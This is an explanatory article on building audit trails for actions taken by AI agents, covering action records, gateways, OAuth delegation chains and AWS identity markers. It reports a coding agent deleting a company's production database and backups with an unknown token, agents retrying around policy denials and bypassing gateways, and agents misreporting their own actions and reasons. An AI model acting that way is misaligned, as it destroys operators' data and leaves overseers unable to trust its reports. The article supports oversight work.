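# Audit trails for actions taken by AI agents

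## What an audit trail is and what an AI agent changes

An audit trail is a chronological record of activity on a computer system that lets someone work out later what happened and who caused it. The glossary entry *audit trail*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives several definitions. The weakest requires only a record of who accessed a system and what operations they performed in a given period. The strongest requires more than a list of logins, because the record must be "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination" of the events around an operation, from its start to its result. The PCI Security Standards Council, which writes security rules for payment cards, also wants the trail to be "independently verifiable", so that readers don't have to trust whoever kept it.

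Audit trails predate AI. NIST's 1997 bulletin *Audit Trails* recommends that each event record include the time, the user's ID, the program or command that started the event, and the result. An organisation may read the trail only when something breaks, or its administrators may use it routinely to check that nobody has harmed the system.

An audit trail has to serve someone who reads it after the events and may have reason to doubt the people involved. Debugging logs and live monitoring look similar and often draw on the same events, but they have different purposes. Programmers write debugging logs to find faults, and include whatever seems likely to help, such as error messages, timings and the values of variables. They can usually thin out or delete these logs after a week without harm. Live monitoring is meant to catch problems while there is still time to act. NIST accepts it as one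 use of audit records, but warns that manual review in real time is "almost never feasible" on large multiuser systems because there are too many records.

### A repair at two in the morning

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with some freedom over the steps. The model itself only produces text, including tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Some organisations also place a gateway between the harness and the target system, which is the database, cloud account, code repository or other system the agent acts on. The gateway checks, forwards and records each request. Production systems are the live systems that users depend on, as opposed to test copies.

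Suppose the checkout service of an online shop starts returning errors at two in the morning. The engineer on call asks an agent to fix them. The agent fetches the service's recent logs, which show requests timing out while they wait for a database connection. It opens a configuration file, raises the maximum number of connections from 20 to 50, and restarts the service. After the restart, the errors stop.

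A colleague who reviews the night's work the next day will want to know:

- What happened? This means every command, in order and with its arguments, including any that failed.
- Who did it? The production system may have recorded only the engineer's name.
- Why this change? A higher limit is one way to stop the timeouts. Finding out what was holding the connections open is another.
- Was it allowed? The shop may let on-call engineers restart services but require a second person's approval for a configuration change.
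- What is different now? The value is 50 where it was 20, but the restart may also have cut off customers in mid-payment, or loaded some other edit that had been waiting in the same file.
- Can anyone believe the record? Someone with access to it, perhaps the agent itself, could have changed it since.

The four items in NIST's basic event record cover much of the "what" and the "who" but omit the reason and the permission. For sensitive applications, NIST also suggests keeping "before" and "after" versions of each modified record so that managers can compare the actual change with the expected one, though it notes that this can take a lot of computing resources.

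*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar case. An agent has read customer records, drafted an email and sent it on behalf of a human operator, and the recipient now reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The paper separates accountability, auditability and auditing, three words that people tend to use loosely. Accountability is the goal, meaning that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability is a property of the system, which must produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence for that purpose. Auditing is the work of reconstructing the behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. In the checkout case, the colleague examining the records is auditing. Auditability determines whether those records exist and are trustworthy enough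 to use, and someone had to settle that before the errors appeared.

Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which is nearly true by definition given how they define the terms. The claim is less obvious if "accountable" is used more loosely, since a company can rule that the on-call engineer answers for everything done on her shift. That rule determines who takes the blame, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the connection limit should go back to 20.

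Nian and colleagues also claim that auditors cannot answer their questions with confidence for most agent systems deployed today. The evidence for this empirical claim is thinner. It includes a scan of six open-source projects that turned up 617 security findings, which they treat as indirect evidence about auditability. They examined no commercial deployments. Their framework, which divides auditability into five dimensions, does not depend on this claim.

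Two of the objections discussed in the paper apply directly to the checkout case. The first is that monitoring is enough. The paper's reply is that a dashboard can display every prompt and tool name and still omit who requested or approved an action. The second is that blocking bad actions matters more than explaining them later. But if a gateway allowed the configuration edit at two in the morning, the colleague still needs to see what it allowed and on what grounds.

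### How an agent differs from a person or a script

A fixed script could have made the same repair, and a reviewer could read the script to learn which commands it was able to issue. The audit trail would then need little more than the script's version, its inputs and the time it ran. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so the same request may lead to different sequences of commands on different nights. A reviewer therefore can't reliably tell from the request alone what the agent did.

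NIST observes that audit trails often let an analyst distinguish operator errors, where the system may have done exactly as instructed, from errors the system created, such as those caused by poorly tested code. An AI agent's error may not fit neatly into either category. The engineer can give a reasonable instruction and the target system can execute every command correctly, but the agent can still choose the wrong step to carry out the instruction.

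PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, met an extreme version of this. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's production database and backups with a single call to its cloud provider. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Landymore's *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* retells the account published by Jer Crane, the company's founder. The agent hit a credential problem during a routine task and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume, which took nine seconds. It used an API token, a string that works as a password for programs. The token carried sweeping authority, and Crane says nobody at the company knew it existed.

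TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* concerns an alleged incident with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That is about 466 files a second, too fast for anyone to read along. A person who mistypes a command may notice before entering the next one, but most human review of an agent's actions has to happen afterward, and there are far more actions to review.

AI agents also make it harder to identify who took an action. Agents often work with a person's credentials, so the target system logs that person's name for both their own commands and the agent's. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, older US guidance for systems that hold classified or sensitive information, requires enough detail to trace an event to the individual or process that took the action "or on whose behalf the actions were taken". Recording only one of these is not enough for an agent, because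 the reviewer needs to know both which agent issued the command and which person it worked for.

An agent may also hand work to other agents. Nian and colleagues describe a chain in which one agent delegates a task to a second, which invokes a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. A log that holds only the second agent's call leaves out where the task came from. In the checkout case, the main agent might have asked a helper agent to read the logs and send back a summary. The main agent would then have based its decision to raise the limit on a summary that the target system never received and could not have recorded.

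### Why asking the agent afterwards does not replace a record

If a human engineer had changed the setting, the colleague could ask her about it. The 1997 bulletin assumes this, and lists the time administrators spend "questioning personnel" among the costs of investigating odd events. An agent will also answer such questions fluently. When Crane asked the agent about the deletion, it replied that it had guessed only staging, a test copy of the system, would be affected, and added "I didn't verify". Landymore rightly cautions that Crane's account is not wholly reliable because it leans heavily on this self-diagnosis. The cloud provider's records could confirm the call, the token and the time, but not that a guess preceded the call.

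The model generates the reply as new output when the question arrives. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, explains that the interface is stateless by default, so the developer sends the full conversation history with every request. Developers can write the earlier assistant messages in that history themselves, so those messages may not have come from the model. A beta feature lets Anthropic's servers keep a conversation, but it expires five minutes after the last request and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use, so it is no longer available the next morning.

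Unless the colleague includes the history with her question, the model has no information about the night in question and can only produce a plausible story. If she includes it, the model works from a record, the transcript. If the transcript is complete, she can check the answer against it, and a model may well help her find her way through a long one. If somebody has cut or altered the transcript, the answer will have the same gaps or errors.

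Even with the history in place, models do not reliably report the reasons for their answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three openly available reasoning models, which write out their "thinking" before they answer. The researchers asked for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and Einstein appeared in over 99% of ordinary answers. They then inserted into the thinking a reason to leave him out, either an extreme one (hatred of humans) or a mild one (propagandists had co-opted his name). Across 50 such questions, the expected item then appeared in 7% to 44% of answers, depending on the model and the kind of reason.

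The models were then asked why the item was missing. When the reason was extreme, Qwen3-8B acknowledged it in 1.0% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 5.1% and Qwen3-235B in 17.9%. When it was mild, the figures were 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9%. Otherwise the models tended to give more respectable reasons, such as keeping the list diverse across fields. The acknowledgment rates may be somewhat too low. The paper describes asking only when the item had dropped out, but it counts 30,000 follow-up questions, one for every altered sample, and some of those samples still had the item on the list. The set-up is also artificial. Still, even Qwen3-235B, which acknowledged the reason most often, left out a mild one more than a quarter of the time, and a reviewer cannot tell from the answer alone whether the reason has been left out.

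Some evidence supports the other side. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), experimenters put an out-of-place word into a Claude model's reply and then asked whether the model had intended it. The model typically said, correctly, that it had not. But when the experimenters also planted an internal representation of the word beforehand, they could get the model to say it had intended the word. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds the results on such self-knowledge mixed and describes the capacity, if it exists, as "narrow, unreliable, and dependent on the experimental setup".

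Reports that agents write at the end of a task, when they still have access to their work, can also omit or misstate what happened. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) examines files with the same name as an ordinary software component, so a program loads them instead of the real one. The stray code ran in 62 trials. Agents expressed some awareness of risk during 46 of these trials but mentioned the security issue in only 13 final reports. One agent, running the model GLM-5.3, reported that the file had never run, although independent audit records confirmed 19 executions.

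People misreport their reasons too. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites experiments from 1977 in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found healthy subjects giving plausible but false explanations of their own choices, with no intent to deceive. The on-call engineer might do the same, but she was there and may remember things that no log captured, such as a phone call from the warehouse or a colleague's warning the week before. A reviewer can check those recollections with other people. The model received all its input that night through the harness, and if nobody saved that input, questioning the model will not recover it.

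## What is recorded for each action, and where

The software around the agent has to save what a reviewer will need while the agent is still working. It does so in action records. An action record is the entry, or set of linked entries, for one attempted action. Each step of the checkout repair gets one, including the steps that only read something. Suppose the shop's gateway held the configuration edit until a second engineer approved it. The action record for the edit might then contain:

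| Field | Entry written before the edit | Entry written after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:13:05.120 UTC | 02:13:05.410 UTC |
| Session | checkout-0212 | checkout-0212 |
| Action | call 7, edit a file | call 7, edit a file |
| Full arguments | checkout configuration file; maximum connections from 20 to 50 | same |
| Policy decision | allowed under rule 14, version 3 (configuration changes need a second person) | same |
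| Approval | database engineer on duty, 02:12:40, for this exact edit | same |
| Result | not yet known | done; the file now reads 50 |
| Error | not yet known | none |

The session identifier links the edit to the log fetch before it and the restart after it, and the call number links the two entries. Without the full arguments, the record would not show whether the agent had raised the limit to 50 or to 5,000.

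The policy decision and the approval need separate fields because a rule can allow an action that nobody has approved. The policy field should include the rule's version, since the shop may later change the rule. The approval should name the exact edit, or an approval for 50 could later be mistaken for one for 500. A result of "done" means only that the file now holds the new value, not that the checkout errors stopped. A full record also includes the delegation chain and a reason field.

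### Why one entry is not enough

If the software writes an entry only after an action, a failure between the two leaves the action unrecorded. For example, if the harness runs on the same machine as the checkout service and the agent restarts that machine, the harness stops before it can write anything, and the log contains an edit but no restart. If the software writes only before an action, the reviewer can see that the action was permitted but not what happened. With both entries, she can see from an opening entry without a closing one that the restart may or may not have happened, and she can check the service itself.

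*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) turns this into a reusable pattern for agent software, with code that writes an entry before a function runs and another after it succeeds or fails. In Yu's abbreviated sample, the error entry leaves the time and session at default values, so if the agent called the same function twice, a reviewer couldn't tell which call had failed.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an individual's Internet-Draft with no official standing, proposes a common log format. Sharif gives another reason to write an entry before the action, arguing that a log written entirely afterwards provides no evidence that a policy check prevented anything. Each record therefore has a label showing whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. For systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, Sharif requires an entry before any action that changes external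 state, such as a configuration update.

A reviewer still has to trust whoever set the label. In Sharif's worked example, a £500 payment, an entry for a sanctions check is labelled "before", but it also gives the check's duration as 145 milliseconds, which the software could not have known until the check was over.

Writing the record before the action also creates a problem when the log store is down, because the shop must then either let the agent act without a record or block the repair until the log store recovers.

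### Refusals, retries and failures

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* lists logging only errors as a common mistake, because reviewers also need the successes to reconstruct a sequence. Logging only successes is just as bad, as Nian and colleagues show with their email case. A policy check blocked the agent's first email. The agent changed the content and tried again, and a person approved the second attempt. If the log contains only the database query and the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rule from the start or found a way around it.

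At the shop, the agent might request a limit of 500, be refused, and then request 50. A reviewer who sees both requests will want to know whether the service needed 50 connections or the agent chose 50 only because it would be allowed. Retries can also repeat an effect. If the first restart request times out but the service restarts anyway, a second request restarts it again and cuts off another group of customers.

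Sharif separates these cases with five outcomes: success, failure, timeout, denied and escalated. "Escalated" means that a person or a more senior agent took over the decision. Software can attach codes to a denial, and the draft defines nine, including one for a missing permission and one for steps attempted in the wrong order.

### Four places to make the record

What a record can contain depends on where the shop makes it. Suppose the agent writes and runs a short script that changes the limit and restarts the service, instead of using an edit tool.

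The agent's own account might be a closing message in which it says it raised the limit and restarted checkout. This record is the easiest to read and may include a reason, but it is also the least reliable, as in the experiment where an agent reported that a file had never run when it was confirmed to have run 19 times.

The harness can save much more: the text the model received, the script, the command that ran it and whatever the script printed. It doesn't record anything the script did but didn't print. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) similarly notes that permission checks on tool calls may miss some of the ways code executes. An agent that can write to the harness's log folder can also change the logs.

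A gateway records each request that passes through it, including those it refuses, and the shop can keep the gateway's storage out of the agent's reach. But if the script contacts the production server directly, the gateway does not record the request. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that intercepts tool calls before they run, and explicitly excludes calls made outside the instrumented software. A gateway at PocketOS could easily have missed the deletion call, because by the founder's account nobody there knew the token existed.

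The target system's log records the requests that reached the system, whatever their route. In this example, it contains a restart at 02:14 under the engineer's name, and perhaps the configuration change. AWS recommends using its own log of this kind, CloudTrail, alongside records from the agent's side. The target system's log does not record an edit that the gateway refused, because the request never arrived, and it normally does not include the prompt or the approval.

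Sharif lets agents with little or no verified identity write their own records, but recommends a separate recording component for better-verified agents because it "has no incentive to omit or alter records". Sharif offers no measurements to support this, and I think the argument is only partly right, because the company that runs both the component and the agent may have a large stake in the outcome. AGTP-LOG, a May 2026 draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, similarly has the log's operator sign each entry so that the agent cannot forge its own trail.

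No single place captures everything, so an audit trail needs records from at least two. Another draft submitted to the IETF, on audit architecture, has several components produce records and links them across the original intent, delegation, authorisation and execution. Even a simple comparison of two logs is useful. If the target system's log contains a restart and the harness's log has no matching call, the restart came by a route that the harness did not cover.

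### A deployed log and a proposed format

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* lists nine types of event that the agent logs automatically: chat responses, model calls, tool calls, the start and end of runs, routing decisions, handoffs between agents, incident status, commands run through Azure's command line, and human approvals or rejections.

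Each tool call produces a start event with the arguments and an end event with the result, and the two share a call ID. If the checkout agent ran on this product and crashed during the restart, the reviewer would find a start event with no end event. Every event also includes a trace ID, so she can follow one request from the engineer's message to the agent's reply. The Azure Activity Log separately records operations on the agent itself, such as its deletion.

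Sharif's format has twelve mandatory fields:

- an ID for the record, the time, and an ID for the session
- the agent's ID and software version, and how well its identity has been verified
- the type of action, its details and its outcome
- the before, during or after label
- the ID of the previous record and a hash of it, which is a short fingerprint computed from its contents

Optional fields include the model used, the duration and any human override. The biggest difference from Microsoft's log is that Sharif's draft allows only a hash of the arguments, whereas Microsoft logs them in full. With the draft's record alone, the colleague at the shop could confirm that a copy of the arguments was correct, but she could not see that the limit went from 20 to 50.

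### Five conditions for a usable record

Nian and colleagues set out five dimensions of auditability, each matching a question that an auditor must answer:

- Action recoverability: what happened?
- Lifecycle coverage: in what context did it happen, including retries, fallbacks and approvals?
- Policy checkability: can software determine from the record whether the action complied?
- Responsibility attribution: who was responsible, back to the person who asked?
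- Evidence integrity: can the auditor trust the record?

Two metrics measure how complete the record is. The *action coverage rate* is the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record. For each action that appears, the record preserves some share of the fields needed to reconstruct it, and *record fidelity* is the average of those shares.

A log's coverage and fidelity can differ. Suppose the checkout repair has four relevant actions (fetch the logs, read the file, edit it, restart), and reconstructing each takes four fields (time, tool, arguments, result). A log that records only the time and tool for all four actions has a coverage of 4/4 = 1 and a fidelity of 2/4 = 0.5. A log that records all four fields for the edit and the restart, but omits the other two actions, has a coverage of 2/4 = 0.5 and a fidelity of 4/4 = 1.

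A phase is an unbroken run of steps of the same kind. *Lifecycle phase coverage* is the share of phases that an auditor can identify from the record, and *gap burden* is the total length of the missing phases, in steps or in time. Suppose the repair consisted of 40 steps of diagnosis, then a refused edit, an approval, a successful edit and a restart, each taking one step. If the log omits the refused edit and the approval, coverage is three phases out of five, or 0.6, and the gap burden is 2 steps. If it omits only the diagnosis, coverage is 0.8 but the gap burden is 40 steps.

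Computing these metrics requires knowing how many actions and phases actually occurred, which an incomplete log doesn't show. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this problem for phases. A missing approval phase may mean that nobody approved the action or that nobody recorded the approval, so they suggest explicitly marking when each phase starts and ends. Researchers know what the agent did in a laboratory test, but an organization using the agent would have to estimate it from a second source, such as the target system's log. Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if its metrics meet thresholds chosen for the deployment, but they give no guidance on how to set them.

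### How one missing field can leave a rule undecidable

One result concerns rules that software can check mechanically. Checking a log against such a rule has three possible outcomes: comply, violate, or undecidable. If there are steps whose records could supply the fields needed to decide the rule, but at least one of those fields is missing from the records of every such step, the outcome is undecidable.

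For the rule "restarts need prior approval", F contains the action, its time, and the approval with its own time. S contains the restart and any approval step. A shop might log every command but have no approval field anywhere.

Suppose an agent needs an engineer's approval before it restarts a service. On Monday the engineer approves the restart at 02:12, and the agent restarts the service at 02:14. On Tuesday the agent restarts it at 02:14 without approval. If the log records only the agent's commands, the entries for the two nights are identical except for the date, and nobody can tell from them which restart broke the rule. Logging more commands would not help, because the log still would not show whether anyone had approved the restart.

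The proof is short because Nian and colleagues define a rule as decidable only when the record contains all of its required fields. They acknowledge that the result is not deep. Their definition is also a little too strict for rules with several conditions. If the shop also banned all restarts during business hours, a restart at noon would break the rule whatever the approval field contained. The conclusion holds for a rule with a single condition, so the shop should write down its rules before it chooses the fields in its log. The software also has to record a "no" in the approval field, because a blank could mean either that nobody approved or that the approval system was down.

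Microsoft's log and Sharif's draft both leave it partly unclear how the approval in the example would be recorded. Microsoft logs approvals as separate events, but its documentation does not list their fields, so it's unclear whether each approval identifies the command it covers. Sharif's draft has no dedicated approval field. A record can note a decision of the type "approve" and cite a policy, and an override field can identify a person who intervened, so two companies could follow the draft and record the same approval differently.

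### How strong the evidence is

Nian and colleagues measure the auditability of existing agents only indirectly, through 617 findings from a scanner that reads code and configuration files without running them. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes the scanner's 57 rules, which look for security flaws such as exposed passwords and tool functions that pass untrusted input to dangerous operations. Tool functions that accept unchecked input from the model account for 64% of the findings. These flaws matter, but their number doesn't show whether a project keeps a good log, or any log at all. Nian and colleagues reply that a system with unchecked inputs cannot produce trustworthy records. That may be true for some of the flaws, but the count is still only a proxy for poor auditability.

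The count may also be too high. The scanner placed only 134 of the 617 findings in its highest confidence tier. A later version produced 680 findings on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. It automatically classed 615 of them (90.4%) as likely false positives, mostly because they concerned privileges that OpenClaw gives its extensions on purpose. The scanner did much better on a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built, where it found 40 of 42 known flaws with 6 false alarms.

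Nian and colleagues also argue that making good records adds little overhead, and their evidence for this is better. It comes from Aegis, the interception system mentioned above. Yuan and colleagues timed 1,000 consecutive tool calls and found that Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and less than about 23 milliseconds for 99% of calls. They tested a local deployment, so a remote gateway would probably add more. The steps they list as timed also don't include signing or storing the record.

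Those steps also seem to take little time. Sharif reports that hashing and signing take about 2 milliseconds per record. *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds tool checks into an operating system, reports 0.73 microseconds for a hash-linked audit entry without a signature. All of these figures come from the designs' own developers. But a model commonly takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the on-call engineer would hardly notice if the true overhead were several times larger. Waiting for human approval takes far longer, and Aegis allows up to five minutes for it.

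Most of this evidence comes from one research group. All three people who wrote *Agent Audit*, and two of the three who wrote *AEGIS*, also wrote *Auditable Agents*. The remaining experiments in *Auditable Agents* use another of the group's tools to work out which agent wrote which part of a text after the logs are gone. The tool assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent, but no such method can restore an approval that left no trace. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and say they have not yet fully audited any single deployed system.

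### What full logging costs

Small records need little storage. Sharif estimates that a record with optional fields takes 800 to 2,000 bytes. An agent that produces 10,000 records a day would fill roughly 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes in a year.

Those records hold hashes instead of content, but saving everything the model reads takes far more space. An example in Microsoft's documentation shows one model call with 29,828 input tokens, the word fragments that models process. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 120 kilobytes, or 60 times the size of Sharif's largest typical record. Ten thousand such calls a day would fill 1.2 gigabytes. Much of this is repetition, because the harness typically resends the earlier conversation with every call. It can instead save each new message once and rebuild the full input later. AWS recommends keeping logs for different periods, from one or two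 weeks for debugging logs to several years for compliance records.

Secrets and personal data are a harder problem. The configuration file the agent opened may contain the database password, and the service's logs may contain customers' names and addresses. If the shop saves all tool output in full, it copies any such data into the audit trail, where it may stay for years.

The usual remedy is to redact, or remove, sensitive values. AWS advises doing this before the software writes the log, since everyone who later opens an unredacted log becomes a data protection concern. Sharif bars raw inputs and outputs from the audit trail altogether, and requires companies that need them to keep them in a separate store with its own access controls, linked by record ID. If someone has a legal right to have their data deleted, the software destroys the record's content and leaves a marker with the original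 ID, the time and the reason for the deletion.

A hash does little to hide a short value, because anyone who knows the format of the edit command can compute the hash for every plausible connection limit and see which one matches. Phone numbers can be recovered from their hashes in the same way.

Redaction can also remove too little or too much. A filter that looks for known patterns may miss a password in an unusual format. A filter that removes too much can make rules undecidable, as a missing approval field does. If the shop blanks out the contents of every file edit, nobody can check a rule that caps the connection limit at 100. Redacting field by field is better, since it can remove the password and keep the connection limit, but somebody must decide in advance which fields a reviewer will need. Nian and colleagues leave open which privacy methods preserve enough detail for an audit.

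## Identifying which agent acted and for whom

An action record can contain every command in full and still be wrong about who issued it. If the on-call engineer lets the agent use her access token, the production log attributes both the edit and the restart to her. The agent might instead use a service account, which is meant for software rather than a person, and the log might then show only "ops-automation". If six engineers and a dozen scheduled scripts share that account, the entry doesn't identify who or what acted.

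Both situations have ordinary causes. A coding assistant on a developer's machine takes its credentials from the developer's local settings. AWS warns that developers often give agents their own administrator credentials, a shared role or a production role. On AWS's hosting service for agents, an agent uses one configured identity for all its operations unless its developers write code to obtain others.

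Even if the shop holds the engineer responsible for everything done on her shift, a record of which agent acted is still useful to the colleague who reviews the night's work. If the colleague decides that the agent raised the connection limit without looking for the cause, she will want to find its other repairs. She can't search for them if they are all recorded under engineers' names. She may also want to withdraw the agent's access without locking the engineer out.

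### What "which agent" can mean

| Meaning | In the checkout repair | What it lets a reviewer do |
|---|---|---|
| Product | the coding assistant and its software version | report a fault to the vendor |
| Model version | the language model that chose the steps | check whether a model change came before the trouble |
| Configuration | the instructions, tools and permissions the shop set | see why the agent was able to restart a service |
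| Session | checkout-0212 | collect every action from that run |
| Responsible person or team | the engineer who asked, and the team that maintains the agent | know whom to ask |

An agent's model and configuration can change separately while its name stays the same. A shop might switch its "checkout-agent" to a new model but keep the same product, or run two sessions of the agent with different tools. Sharif's proposed log format makes recording the model optional, so a log could follow the format and still not show that the model had changed. To record the configuration, the shop can store each version of the instructions and tool list once and put only the version number in the action record.

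The on-call engineer and the team that maintains the agent should also be recorded separately. The engineer is the start of the delegation chain, the ordered list of principals from the person who asked to the component that acted. A principal is the person, service or agent whose identity and permissions a request carries. The maintaining team made no request that night, so its name has to come from another source, such as a register of the company's agents.

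### Delegation with OAuth token exchange

OAuth is a widely used framework for giving a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, sets out an IETF standard, RFC 8693, under which a token can identify both a person and whoever is acting for her. In the checkout case it would work like this:

1. The engineer signs in and receives a token about herself. This token can include a `may_act` claim, which names the agent that may act for her. (A claim is a named statement inside a token.)
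2. The harness obtains a separate token for the agent.
3. The harness sends both to the authorization server, the service that issues tokens. The engineer's token goes in as the subject token and the agent's as the actor token. The harness also states which system it wants to reach and what it wants to do there.
4. The server validates both tokens and can check the `may_act` claim. If its policy allows the delegation, it issues a new token that identifies both parties.
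5. The agent presents the new token to the production system, which can write both identities into its log.

Without its expiry time and signature, the new token might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "shop-login",
  "aud": "production-control",
  "scope": "config:write service:restart",
  "sub": "oncall-engineer",
  "act": { "sub": "checkout-agent" }
}
```

The first two lines identify the server that issued the token and the system that should accept it. The scope limits what the agent can do with the token. The subject claim, `sub`, identifies the engineer, and the actor claim, `act`, identifies the agent using her authority.

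The token shows that the agent had authority to edit configuration and restart services on the engineer's behalf, but not that she asked for a limit of 50 or knew the agent would change the limit at all. For that, the reviewer needs the session's transcript or an approval that names the edit.

Suppose the checkout agent now hands the restart to a helper agent. The helper exchanges the token it received for a new one, and the server nests one actor claim inside another:

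```
{
  "sub": "oncall-engineer",
  "act": {
    "sub": "restart-helper",
    "act": { "sub": "checkout-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one and the most deeply nested is the earliest, so a reviewer reads the chain as engineer, checkout agent, restart helper. Under the standard, the production system must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when deciding whether to allow the restart. Earlier actors are "informational only", and their claims are mainly useful to someone who reads the log later. A company that wanted to refuse any restart requested through an experimental agent could not base that rule on a nested claim and still follow the standard.

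The authorization server decides whether to issue a token with an actor claim, and the OAuth token exchange standard, RFC 8693, leaves each deployment to decide how far to trust the parties. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that RFC 8693 permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating the chain across several exchanges. One company's server might keep the whole chain while another's keeps only the latest actor, and a reviewer who saw a short chain couldn't tell whether earlier actors had been dropped. Their draft proposes six profiles to fix this, including ones that disclose the full chain, part of it or only the current actor.

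An actor claim also doesn't reliably show that the actor is an AI agent. In the standard's example, the actor is an administrator working on behalf of a user. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to classify actors, because the existing specifications have none. Until something like it becomes standard, the shop has to rely on its own naming rules or its register to know that "restart-helper" is an agent and not an old script.

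### How impersonation hides the agent

In step 3, the harness could have sent only the engineer's token, with no actor token. The exchange could then produce only impersonation, with the engineer as the new token's subject and no actor claim. In Jones's definition, the agent receives her rights within the limits of the token and is "indistinguishable" from her to the system it contacts. A token that was valid for one minute and allowed only restarting one service would limit the damage, but the log would still show that the engineer restarted checkout.

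Impersonation is attractive because the target system has to handle only one identity, and an older system's log may have room for only one. The agent's identity may still be recorded elsewhere. The authorization server could log the exchange, although the standard doesn't require anyone else to know that impersonation is happening. Tokens can also include a `client_id` claim, which identifies the program that requested them. If the production system logs that claim, the reviewer has a good clue that the engineer didn't type the command, but if the whole company shares one client ID, she can't use it to identify the session that issued the command.

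Giving the agent the engineer's token, as in the opening example, is worse for the audit trail. The authorization server has no token exchange to log, and any client ID in the token identifies the program the engineer used to sign in, not the agent.

### Source identity and agent markers in AWS

On AWS, people and programs often act through roles. A role is a set of permissions that someone takes on for a limited session, and many people can use the same one. AWS acknowledges that working out who had acted through a role used to require complex infrastructure.

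AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* describes the remedy, a short text value called the source identity. An administrator can require everyone who takes on a role to supply one, such as a user name. AWS's CloudTrail log then records it with the session's later actions. Nobody can change the value during the session, and it persists if the session takes on a second role. If the checkout agent moves from a role that reads logs to one that changes production, CloudTrail still records the engineer's name.

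AWS does not control the value of the source identity, so a harness could supply any name unless the administrator writes a rule that restricts it, for example to the caller's own user name. The value is also a single string of at most 64 characters, so it suits one identity better than a chain. The shop could put the engineer's name in the source identity and "checkout-0212" in the role session name, a separate label that CloudTrail also records. CloudTrail does not capture the source identity when an AWS service acts on behalf of someone who signed in through a company directory.

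AWS also has markers specifically for AI agents. They depend on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which AWS describes as a standardized way for agents to discover tools, call them with structured inputs and receive structured outputs. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools. When an agent works through one of the several servers that AWS manages, the server forwards the request with the caller's credentials and adds two markers. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` shows that the request came through an AWS-managed MCP server, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` identifies the server. AWS adds both on its own side, so a caller cannot forge them. The shop can also use them in permission rules, for instance to let the engineer delete stored files but refuse the same deletion through an MCP server.

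CloudTrail records the MCP server's name in three fields, including `invokedBy`, but only if the shop has turned on logging for "data events", the category AWS puts these entries in. AWS's sample entry contains a role called DeveloperRole, a session called developer-session and the MCP server's name. A reviewer could tell from this that the request came through MCP but not which agent sent it, because requests from Claude Code and AWS's own assistant, Kiro, would be logged under the same server name. She also couldn't identify the developer unless the shop put people's names in its session labels or required a source identity.

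The MCP server's own entries fill some of these gaps. According to AWS, each tool call produces an entry with the request's exact parameters and an MCP session ID. If the user signed in through OAuth, another entry contains the ID of the client program, and later calls include a reference to that sign-in. A reviewer who joins these entries can trace a call to the client program and the person who authorized it.

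A company that runs its own MCP server gets no automatic markers, so it has to change the server's code to attach session tags, such as "AccessType: AI", when the server assumes a role. CloudTrail records these tags in the log entry for that step, and a reviewer uses the session name to find the calls that followed. AWS's sample code names every session "mcp-server-session". A company that copied it would have trouble telling simultaneous sessions apart, so it should generate a new name for each one.

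### How far the AWS markers travel

AWS documents the two markers for requests that an MCP server makes to an AWS service. Suppose the checkout agent uses an MCP server to start an update in CloudFormation, a service that creates and changes resources from a template, and CloudFormation then changes a database. The request to CloudFormation should be marked, but AWS doesn't promise that CloudFormation's request to the database will be.

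An older mechanism covers some of these later requests. AWS's *Forward access sessions* (2025) explains how one service can pass the caller's identity, permissions and session attributes to the next. A key called `aws:CalledVia` lists the services in order, so the database request would show that it came through CloudFormation. But the list may not include the MCP server, and it is absent if CloudFormation uses its own role. An organization that wants to rely on the MCP markers beyond the first request would need to test them on the services it uses.

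An agent can also bypass the MCP server. If it can run shell commands, it can use AWS's command line with the engineer's credentials, and the request arrives without any marker. AWS acknowledges this as a "scope boundary". The marker is good evidence that a request came through an AWS-managed MCP server, but a request without it could have come from either a person or an agent.

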